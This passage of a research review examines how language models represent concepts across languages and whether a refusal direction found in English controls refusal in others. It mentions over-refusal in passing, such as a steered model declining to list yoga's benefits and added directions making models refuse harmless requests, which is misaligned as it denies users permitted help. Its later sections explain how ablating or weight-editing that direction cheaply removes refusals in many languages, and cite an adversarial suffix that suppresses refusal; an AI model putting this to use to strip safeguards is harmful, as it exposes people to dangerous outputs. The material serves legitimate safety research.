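Each $v_i$ is a feature, a direction that stays the same for every input. The number $f_i(h)$ measures how active that feature is, and for any input it is zero for most features. The constant $b$ is an offset, and $\epsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the sum does not capture. Researchers can check whether the same feature is active in two languages, and turn it off to see what changes.

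Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammatical concepts in 23 languages. They compared Llama 3 8B, whose training data was more than 90% English, with Aya 23 8B. For each concept, such as number or tense, and each language that has it, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from middle-layer activations. Then they found the 32 features that most influenced that classifier.

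The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, counting the features on both lists as a share of those on at least one. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. The overlap was similar in the two models, so a balanced training mix doesn't seem necessary for languages to share features.

Turning off every feature that appeared on at least two languages' lists cut the classifiers' accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to chance. Turning off only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

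The features also affect what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to an extreme value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, and this often changed the present tense to the past or a singular to a plural. But the edits sometimes produced nonsense, and some features that strongly influenced a classifier's predictions had little effect on the output.

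The overlap may be somewhat inflated because the autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text and so may have few features specific to, say, Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the features reconstruct text in other languages well, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the calculations inside the layers. A feature in one layer can contribute to every later layer. Researchers can therefore trace a chain of influence from the prompt to the answer.

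The chains for the three languages had much in common. The model detects the size of "small" and the request for an opposite with features that are active in many languages, while other features track the language of the prompt. Anthropic could edit the size, the request and the language separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" produced a synonym, and replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot". Although the replacement features came from English prompts, the model still gave appropriate answers in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be set to about four times their natural activation to change the answer, which suggests that the identified features are only part of the mechanism.

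The measured amount of sharing depends on what counts as shared. Of the 27 features in the parts of the chain classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

Sharing also seems to increase with model size. Anthropic compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations and counted the features active in both versions as a share of those active in either. Relative to unrelated paragraphs, this overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the gain was largest between languages with different scripts. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if it holds, experiments on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters underestimate how much the largest models share across languages.

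### Does the model work in English?

The best way to distinguish an English pivot from a language-neutral space is to look at models in which English doesn't dominate the training data. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to ordinary Wikipedia sentences in several models. In the middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3, representations of Chinese text were closest to English tokens, while in Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, representations of English text were closest to Chinese tokens. In BLOOM, which has a fairly balanced training mix, no language dominated the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

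BLOOM is therefore the most informative case. If it still represents translations similarly, a model can share concepts without routing them through any one language. To test this, Wu and colleagues used cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value means little by itself, because a model's activations on unrelated sentences can also be similar. So they compared 5,260 English sentences with their professional Chinese translations and subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. In all four models, BLOOM included, translations were more similar than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

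Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the same idea by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The models were small, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and the English share of the data ranged from 90% to 20%. For each transcoder feature, they calculated the share $p_\ell$ of its activity that fell in each language $\ell$, using a balanced sample of text, and combined the shares into a multilingual score:

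$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell \log p_\ell.$$

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In every mixture, the average score rose towards the middle layers and fell again towards the output. Another model, trained only on the four languages other than English, showed the same rise and fall, although it can't have been using English as a pivot.

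Even models trained separately on different languages represent matching sentences somewhat similarly. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) gave *The Little Prince* to three models, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French, each in its own language. Separately trained models have arbitrary axes, so Zada and colleagues learned a rotation from one model's activations to another's on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The correlation between matching sentences rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.12 in the last.

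These correlations are weak, but the models had no training language in common, so the resemblance probably reflects what people write about in every language. However, the comparison needed a rotation, and two models can arrange meanings similarly without using the same directions. A refusal direction carries over directly only if the directions are the same. Zada and colleagues didn't need a rotation when they compared languages within a single multilingual model.

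English still has a larger role than other languages in models trained mostly on English. In the models of Harrasse and colleagues, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training data grew. Anthropic found that the shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku often had stronger direct links to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional language-specific features. These stronger links could explain much of what the logit lens shows. The lens reads activations through the output matrix, so a language-neutral concept with strong links to English words will show up as English.

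The evidence favours a mostly neutral space that leans towards whichever language dominates training. A sharper test would use concepts that English has no word for. Dumas and colleagues mention one such word, the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature), but didn't study words of this kind. The closest thing to such a test so far is a single feature that Brinkmann and colleagues found to be among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. English marks gender only in its pronouns, so a literal translation into English would lose most of that information.

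An English direction can also change behaviour in another language, which may matter more for refusal. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama 3's middle-layer activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency. Sentiment is closer to harmfulness than the translation of "lemon" is, though it is still a much simpler concept.

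### Where in the model the languages meet

The early layers have to assemble words from tokens, which is harder in some languages than in others. Harrasse and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the text used to build the vocabulary, but the resulting vocabulary still split Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its first few layers to put them back together. Near the output, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. Replacing one language's features with another's made the model more likely to answer in the second language.

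The same study suggests why sharing features in the middle layers doesn't guarantee equal performance across languages. When Harrasse and colleagues gave a model extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the late layers. The model already had many of the shared features, but they were only weakly connected to words in those languages.

Yang and colleagues locate the semantic bottleneck, the layer from which their defence trains refusal, with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of points falls into given groups. For one activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

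$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which is close to 1 if the activation sits well inside its own group and negative if it is closer to another one. The average over all activations is $S$. Yang and colleagues group the same activations in two ways. Grouping by meaning puts all the translations of one request together, while grouping by language puts all the Swahili requests together, all the English ones together, and so on. The bottleneck is the layer where the first grouping beats the second by the most:

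$$L^{s} = \arg\max_{l}\,\big[S_l(\text{meaning}) - S_l(\text{language})\big].$$

They located it in seven models, between about 44% and 68% of the way through the layers.

| Model | Bottleneck layer | Total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 32 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 | 28 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29 | 48 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29 | 64 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21 | 36 | 58.3% |
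| Qwen3 14B | 25 | 40 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 42 | 64 | 65.6% |

The bottleneck comes earlier in larger Qwen2.5 models but later in larger Qwen3 models, so size doesn't predict its position, and developers would have to measure it in each model. The choice of translation software made no visible difference to its position.

Translations of the same request cluster together around the bottleneck layer, which is evidence that languages share concepts there. In Llama 3.1 8B, this includes requests in Swahili and Bengali. The existence of a bottleneck isn't evidence by itself, because the formula always selects a layer, even in a model that shares no concepts across languages. The score is also an average over languages, so one language could be represented differently from the others without moving the bottleneck much.

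### A language that never reaches the middle

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found such a language. In a mixture-of-experts model, now a common design for large models, each layer contains many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router's choices show directly which parts of the model process a sentence. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged these choices over each sentence and compared them with the choices for its English translation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

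The study covered four open models and twelve languages besides English. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the clearest case, routing for the other languages diverged from routing for English a lot in the first and last layers and little in between. Differences in subject matter produced a weaker, opposite pattern. The routing of English medical and mathematical text differed most from that of general text in the middle layers, as expected if those layers are organised by content.

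Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, was the exception. Its routing stayed far from that of English through all the layers, and the models scored little better than chance on a reading test in Bambara. Across languages, the further the middle-layer routing was from English, the worse the model did on the test. The correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, a small model trained on English, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In OLMoE, the distance from English dipped in the middle layers for French and Chinese, but not for most of the languages.

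A correlation like this could arise because having more text in a language improves both shared routing and performance. To test whether routing itself affects performance, Bandarkar and colleagues identified the middle-layer experts that specialise in mathematics or medicine in English and made the router favour them for questions in other languages. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2% fairly consistently across three models and more than 15 languages, while similar changes outside the middle layers lowered it. The gains are small compared with the gaps between languages, but they are evidence that poor access to shared experts contributes to those gaps.

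### Where the evidence is thin

Most of these experiments cover only a few languages, all with plenty of text online. Wu and colleagues measured sentence similarity only between English and Chinese. Anthropic used three languages, and Harrasse and colleagues used five. The result for Bambara is a reason not to assume that the findings hold for languages such as Zulu and Yoruba.

Much of the causal evidence also concerns simple content, such as single words, opposites and grammatical endings. A harmful request combines an action, a target and a purpose, and may be harmful only because of the combination. Mismatched sentences usually differ in topic, so a model that represented only the topic in the same way across languages could beat a baseline built from them. Beating that baseline therefore doesn't show that a model shares representations of such combinations across languages.

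Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test, but only in English. They compared sentences with a formal notation for their meaning, then swapped the names in the notation, so that the words stayed the same but the buyer became the seller. The Llama models' activations for a sentence were still closer to those for the correct notation than to those for the swapped one. BLOOM did little better than chance, so the model that gives the best evidence for sharing concepts without a pivot language seems to represent these roles poorly.

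Another difficulty is that a model can use the same parts in different ways for two languages. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. The model's task was to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. The researchers traced the signals that made each head attend to a particular token. A signal here is the part of an activation that lies along a few specific directions.

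In four languages, the models reused many of the same attention heads, but the signals those heads responded to were often specific to the language. These signals differed less between related languages. The models were small, with at most about 2 billion parameters, and were tested on a single task, but the result shows that counting shared components can overstate how similarly a model processes two languages. If refusal works like this, the same heads could trigger it in English and Swahili while responding to different directions, and a direction found using English prompts would have little effect on Swahili ones.

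## Does a refusal direction found in one language work in others?

A refusal direction found with English prompts also controls refusal in most other languages tested so far. Removing it makes a model answer harmful requests in languages as different as German, Thai and Korean, and adding it makes the model refuse them. Adding it has less effect in languages such as Yoruba and Bashkir, where the model rarely refuses without it. Directions computed from prompts in those languages work even less well, and removing them may not suppress refusal even in the same language.

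### Finding the direction in English

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions and computed the difference in means, $r = \mu - \nu$, where $\mu$ is the average activation on the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the average on the harmless ones. Repeating this at every layer for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply gave them many candidate vectors. They tested each candidate on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, with little other change in the model's output.

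Arditi and colleagues then scaled the chosen vector to length 1, giving $\hat r$, and tested it by ablation and addition. They ablated it at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. They added $\alpha\hat r$ only at the layer the vector came from, with $\alpha$ equal to the distance between the two averages. This moves the activation of a typical harmless prompt to about where the activations of harmful prompts lie along the direction.

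Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The experiment doesn't establish what the direction represents. The two sets of instructions differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse them, and subtracting the averages can't separate these differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger", or may not match any concept people have a word for.

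They also found that an attack can prevent refusal while leaving the direction in place. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, they optimised a string of characters to prevent refusal and appended it to harmful requests. Activation along the direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had little effect. The attention heads that normally wrote most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This was one string in one small model, but it shows how refusal can fail when activation along the direction is too weak. Translating a request into Yoruba might weaken the activation in a similar way.

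### One direction or several?

Later work found that refusal has more than one dimension. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for vectors that made refusal more likely the more of the vector they added, and whose ablation unlocked harmful answers without changing harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination

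$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

also controls refusal, though less reliably as the number of directions grows. Geometrically, these combinations form a cone.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because removing one in an early layer can weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions whose removal left the strength of the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, attack success rose with each additional direction they removed, and removing four together worked better than removing the difference in means. At least in that model, refusals don't all depend on a single direction.

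Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusing to help with crimes, to answer questions that were too vague and to do tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

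Adding almost any of the 11 directions nevertheless had the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested each one on 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unedited model responded correctly to about half of each group. At the strengths they report, most directions made the model refuse over 90% of both groups, so its overall accuracy stayed close to 50%. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to expressions of confusion.

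Ablation distinguished between the kinds of refusal better. Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals of dangerous requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals across the whole set. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core of features and also have some of their own.

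These findings don't contradict the experiments by Arditi and colleagues, who showed that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals of harmful requests but didn't show that the model has no other refusal directions.

The extra directions may matter less outside English. *Minionese* fits cones of five directions to activations in 18 languages and measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along each direction. On the first direction, the gap in a Qwen2.5 model was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 2.8 in English and 0.75 elsewhere. On the other four directions, the gap outside English was close to zero or negative. If the directions that cause refusal follow the same pattern, other languages share only one of the several that English has. But *Minionese* measured the gaps without adding or removing the directions, so we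 can't tell from this result how many of them control refusal in each language.

### Fourteen languages, one direction

To test whether an English direction affects refusal in other languages, Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse. With Google Translate, they translated the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. In each language they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute directions, a smaller set to choose the best one, and 572 other harmful prompts for the test. They translated the replies into English where necessary and used a classifier called WildGuard to identify refusals.

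Before any edit, the models complied with between 0.4% (Gemma 2 9B) and 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) of the harmful English requests. In 12 of the other 13 languages, the highest compliance rate was 29.2%, for Korean in Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was Yoruba, where Gemma complied with 56.6% of requests, Qwen with 74.0% and Llama with 82.9%. Wang and colleagues call languages with reliable refusals "safety-aligned", and their paper's title limits its claim to those languages.

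Ablating the English refusal direction substantially raised compliance in every safety-aligned language and every model tested, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, which had refused reliably in most languages. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied 57% of the time, ablation raised compliance to 87%, so many of Gemma's Yoruba refusals must have depended on the English direction.

Refusal directions from several languages other than English also work across languages. Wang and colleagues computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, and ablating any one of them brought compliance close to 90% or above in all the safety-aligned languages. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba also rose above 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba direction generally did not, although it worked better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

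Ablation could also raise compliance by damaging the model too badly for it to produce proper refusals. Wang and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 8B with English prompts. Removing the chosen direction cut refusals from 99% to 2% but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing either of two other difference vectors, taken from different positions, lowered the MMLU score more, to about 66, but the model still refused 100% and 55% of requests. The effect on refusal is therefore specific to the chosen direction.

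Compliance is a looser measure than attack success, because a model can agree to a request without doing what the person wanted. In one Korean example, Gemma agreed to produce a campaign meant to humiliate people but wrote one that supported them. Wang and colleagues found such replies in a fairly small share of cases.

Adding the English, German or Thai vector reduced compliance to zero or close to zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception, as adding the English vector to Gemma reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%.

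These experiments are strong evidence that one internal signal can trigger refusal in many languages. The researchers chose the English direction using only English prompts, so they did not select it for working in Thai. Finding similar vectors in two languages would have been much weaker evidence, because those vectors might not have affected refusal in either language.

The direction shared across languages is specific to each model, though. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a refusal direction in LLaDA 8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The direction carried over between English and Chinese, but had no measurable effect when the researchers added it to Llama 3 8B's activations. This is unsurprising because separately trained models have different axes in their activation spaces.

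### Parallel directions and uneven separation

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to their finding that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, so ablating one language's direction removes most of another's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between one language's refusal direction and the difference-in-means vectors of other languages peaked at around layer 12 of 32.

Parallel directions alone are weak evidence that languages share a refusal direction. PolyRefuse contains the same prompts in every language, and its harmful prompts come from different collections than its harmless ones. Any difference in topic or style between those collections would carry over into the translations and make the vectors similar, even if the vectors had nothing to do with refusal. The ablation experiments largely address this objection, because removing a difference in topic probably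 wouldn't stop refusals.

*Minionese* seems to contradict the parallel geometry. Besides the near-right angles for the lowest-resource languages, it reports angles of 40 to 65 degrees between the harmfulness directions of English and those of other high-resource languages. But those angles compare the weights of trained classifiers instead of differences in means. If harmful and harmless activations in a language $\ell$ are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma_\ell$, the ideal classifier has weights

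$$w_\ell \propto \Sigma_\ell^{-1}(\mu_\ell - \nu_\ell).$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to axes along which prompts vary a lot for other reasons. Two languages can therefore have parallel differences in means but quite different classifiers. This could explain why the English direction affects refusal in languages whose classifiers differ from the English one.

If the directions are nearly parallel, something else must explain why a model refuses less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which also served to locate the semantic bottleneck. A higher score means that harmful and harmless prompts in one language form more distinct clusters. Each cell in the table gives the compliance rate and then the silhouette score.

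| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% / 0.50 | 9.6% / 0.39 | 0.4% / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% / 0.22 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 1.4% / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% / 0.23 | 14.9% / 0.20 | 3.1% / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% / 0.24 | 21.0% / 0.21 | 4.5% / 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% / 0.32 | 74.0% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

The silhouette score is a poor predictor of where refusal will fail. English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba has the lowest only in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scores second highest, well above German, even though the models comply with most harmful Yoruba requests and few German ones.

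Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba clusters are compact but close together. This is plausible because the score is the difference between two distances divided by the larger one, so shrinking every distance to a tenth would leave it unchanged. Refusal probably depends on how far an activation extends along the refusal direction, which would also shrink to a tenth. A model could therefore separate harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts clearly, but by too small a distance to trigger refusal. The score doesn't show whether the model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it but doesn't refuse.

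Wang and colleagues also compared harmful prompts within a single language, subtracting the average activation of refused prompts from that of answered ones to get what they call a jailbreak vector. When they removed this vector from prompts that the models had answered, the models refused at least 75% of them in all six languages tested, which included Japanese and Thai but not Yoruba. When they added it to refused prompts, Qwen and Gemma answered between 20% and 38% of them, and Llama answered more in most languages. So even in languages where refusal usually works, a modest shift in the activations can change whether a model refuses or answers.

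### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with both little training data and frequent failures, so the Yoruba results might not have applied to other languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested one model, Qwen2.5 14B, in three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). Before any edit, the model complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

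High baselines make ablation hard to judge. In Tajik, compliance can rise by only 8 percentage points, however well a direction works. Ivanova therefore calculates what share of the possible increase actually occurred:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that refusals became more common. When Ivanova ablated the English direction, compliance in Belarusian rose from 0.247 to 0.998, which gives

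$$\Delta = \frac{0.998 - 0.247}{1 - 0.247} \approx 1.00.$$

When Ivanova ablated Bashkir's own direction, compliance in Bashkir fell from 0.879 to 0.722:

$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} \approx -1.30.$$

The table shows compliance after ablation for every pair of languages, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
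|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.26) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English direction removed most of the remaining refusals in all four languages. Compliance in Bashkir rose by only about 10 points, but that was 81% of the possible increase. A direction found in Belarusian, which has far less text online than English, also worked well in English and Tajik. A language with little training data can therefore still yield a useful direction.

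Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions have no reliable effect on refusal in any language. This holds for the Bashkir direction on English requests, but it is too strong for the Tajik direction. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, far more than sampling error could explain.

Ablating the Bashkir direction didn't measurably remove refusals in Bashkir, and compliance fell from 88% to 72%, a drop well outside the margin of error. Perhaps ablation damaged the model's replies in Bashkir, and WildGuard counted some of the damaged ones as refusals. The size of the negative value isn't very informative, because $\Delta$ can't exceed 1 but has no comparable lower limit. When a model starts with few refusals, a moderate increase in them produces a very large negative number.

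### Why rare refusals give a poor direction

A difference in means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. For a given language, it is roughly

$$\mu - \nu = \pi a\,\hat r + d + e.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the harmful prompts that the model is about to refuse, and $a$ is how far an upcoming refusal moves the activation along the true refusal direction $\hat r$. The vector $d$ contains all the other average differences, such as topic, wording and quirks of translation, and $e$ is sampling error.

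In English, $\pi$ is close to 1, so the refusal term can dominate. If the model refuses only one harmful request in ten in another language, that term shrinks to about a tenth of its English size, while $d$ and $e$ need not shrink. The resulting vector may then mostly describe differences in the prompts' content rather than refusal. With 128 prompts in each set, the typical length of $e$ is one eighth ($\sqrt{2/128}$) of the typical distance between a prompt's activation and its group's average. A larger sample would reduce $e$ but not $d$.

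Wang and colleagues tried to keep $\pi$ high by discarding harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. They judged this from the probability that the reply would start with a token that often opens a refusal in that language. In most of the languages for which they list these tokens, the list includes the word for "I" or the start of a phrase containing it, which can also open an ordinary answer. If a model rarely refuses in a language, a strict filter leaves few prompts, and a loose one lets through prompts that the model will answer.

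Choosing among the candidate vectors is harder too. The method keeps the vector whose removal most reduces refusal on a small validation set. If the model refuses almost nothing in that set, removing a useless candidate will reduce refusal about as much as removing a good one.

A partly correct direction could explain the mixed results for Tajik. Suppose that an activation extends a distance $s$ along $\hat r$, and that the estimated direction has cosine similarity $c$ with $\hat r$ but otherwise points along axes where the activation is zero. Ablating the estimate leaves

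$$s' = s(1 - c^2).$$

With $c = 0.5$, three quarters of the signal remains. That might still be enough to trigger refusal in English, where the signal is strong, but not in Belarusian, where it is probably weaker. The Tajik and Bashkir directions both had more effect on Belarusian than on English, as this account predicts.

The best layer may also differ between languages. In Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarity −0.01). But similarity to English peaked at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. A direction from one of those layers might work better, although Ivanova didn't test this by ablation.

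Results from three languages in a single model can't establish a general rule. The prompts are also machine translations. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and the check was weakest for Bashkir. Poor translations would blur the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, making a useful direction harder to find. Still, as with Yoruba, the English direction affects refusal in these languages, but their own directions transfer poorly.

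### One repair for many languages

If languages share a refusal direction, developers could improve refusal in many languages at once by finding the direction in English and strengthening it, without collecting examples in each language. This seems to work for languages with moderate failures. When Ivanova added the English direction to Qwen2.5 14B, compliance with harmful Belarusian requests fell from 24% to 1%.

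Adding the direction prevented only about half of the harmful compliance in the languages where refusal was weakest. Compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Wang and colleagues found a similar proportional drop for Yoruba in Gemma, from 58% to 28%.

Harmless requests are a more serious difficulty. Adding $\alpha\hat r$ increases the projection of every prompt by the same amount:

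$$(s_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha) - (s_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha) = s_{\text{harmful}} - s_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding the direction doesn't change the gap between harmful and harmless prompts at that layer. If the model refuses when the projection passes some threshold, adding the direction has the same effect as lowering the threshold. This helps if harmful requests score clearly higher than harmless ones but still fall short of the threshold. If the two groups overlap, the model will refuse many harmless requests as well. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova reports how often the models refused harmless requests in low-resource languages after addition.

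Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, measured this for some models in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, four languages of Nigeria. The method raises an activation's projection onto the English direction to a chosen minimum $\alpha$ and leaves it alone if it is already higher:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The results varied widely. In Mistral 7B, the refusal rate for harmful Igala requests rose by 75 percentage points, and the model refused only 6% of harmless ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rate for harmful Hausa requests rose by 51 points, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B refused every harmless Igala request. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rate for harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 points in all four languages, but Faruna didn't measure how often that model refused harmless requests.

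Some of these gains may not reflect real refusals. In a manual check of 128 replies, most of the smaller models' apparent refusals were statements that the model was unsure of the language. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba were genuine.

Faruna also reports that the English direction fails in Arabic in every model, but Wang and colleagues found that it transfers. Before any edit, Qwen2.5 7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests in Faruna's study and about 84% in Wang and colleagues' study. The prompts differed, but such a large gap suggests that the studies also counted refusals differently. Faruna's Arabic result is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction.

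### One edit that disables refusal in all of them

Because the refusal signal is shared across languages, anyone who can edit a model's activations can use English prompts to find one direction and remove most refusals in every language where the model refuses reliably. They don't need to know those languages or have harmful examples in them.

The edit can also be made permanent by changing the model's weights so that no component writes to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that this has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction from the activations, because the residual stream is the sum of what those components write. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the procedure cost less than $5 in computing and required no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

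The edited models kept most of their other abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell more consistently. This may be because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse.

The default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, made attacks less successful on some of the edited models. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 23% with its default system prompt and 80% without it. In Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference. System prompts offer little protection for open models anyway, since someone who can edit the weights can also leave out the prompt.

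Ablating one language's refusal direction can remove most refusals even from a model that refuses well in many languages. Before ablation, Gemma 2 9B complied with fewer than 8% of harmful requests in 13 of the 14 languages that Wang and colleagues tested. After they ablated the German, Chinese or Thai direction, it complied with around 90% or more in every language tested. Training in more languages would probably not help if refusal in every language still relied on the same direction.

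Disabling refusal is also easier than repairing it. Ablation only has to remove a signal that the model already uses, and it worked even on the few refusals left in Bashkir and Tajik. A repair has to make the signal strong enough on harmful requests while keeping it weak on harmless ones. Adding one fixed vector can't widen the gap in signal between harmful and harmless requests, so it is least useful in the languages where that gap is smallest.

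## Which neurons and features do languages share when a model refuses?

Refusal in several languages depends partly on the same neurons, typically well under 1% of those that researchers examined. Switching these neurons off makes a model answer harmful requests in all these languages, as one would expect if a single direction controls refusal across languages. Studies disagree about how much of refusal the shared neurons account for. In some models, the features that predict harmful answers overlap with those that represent the language, so changing one can change the other.

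### Safety neurons in the attention layers

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched for such neurons in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They define a neuron as one row or column of the matrices in an attention layer. Its importance for a prompt $x$ is how far the model's output vector moves when they switch the neuron off:
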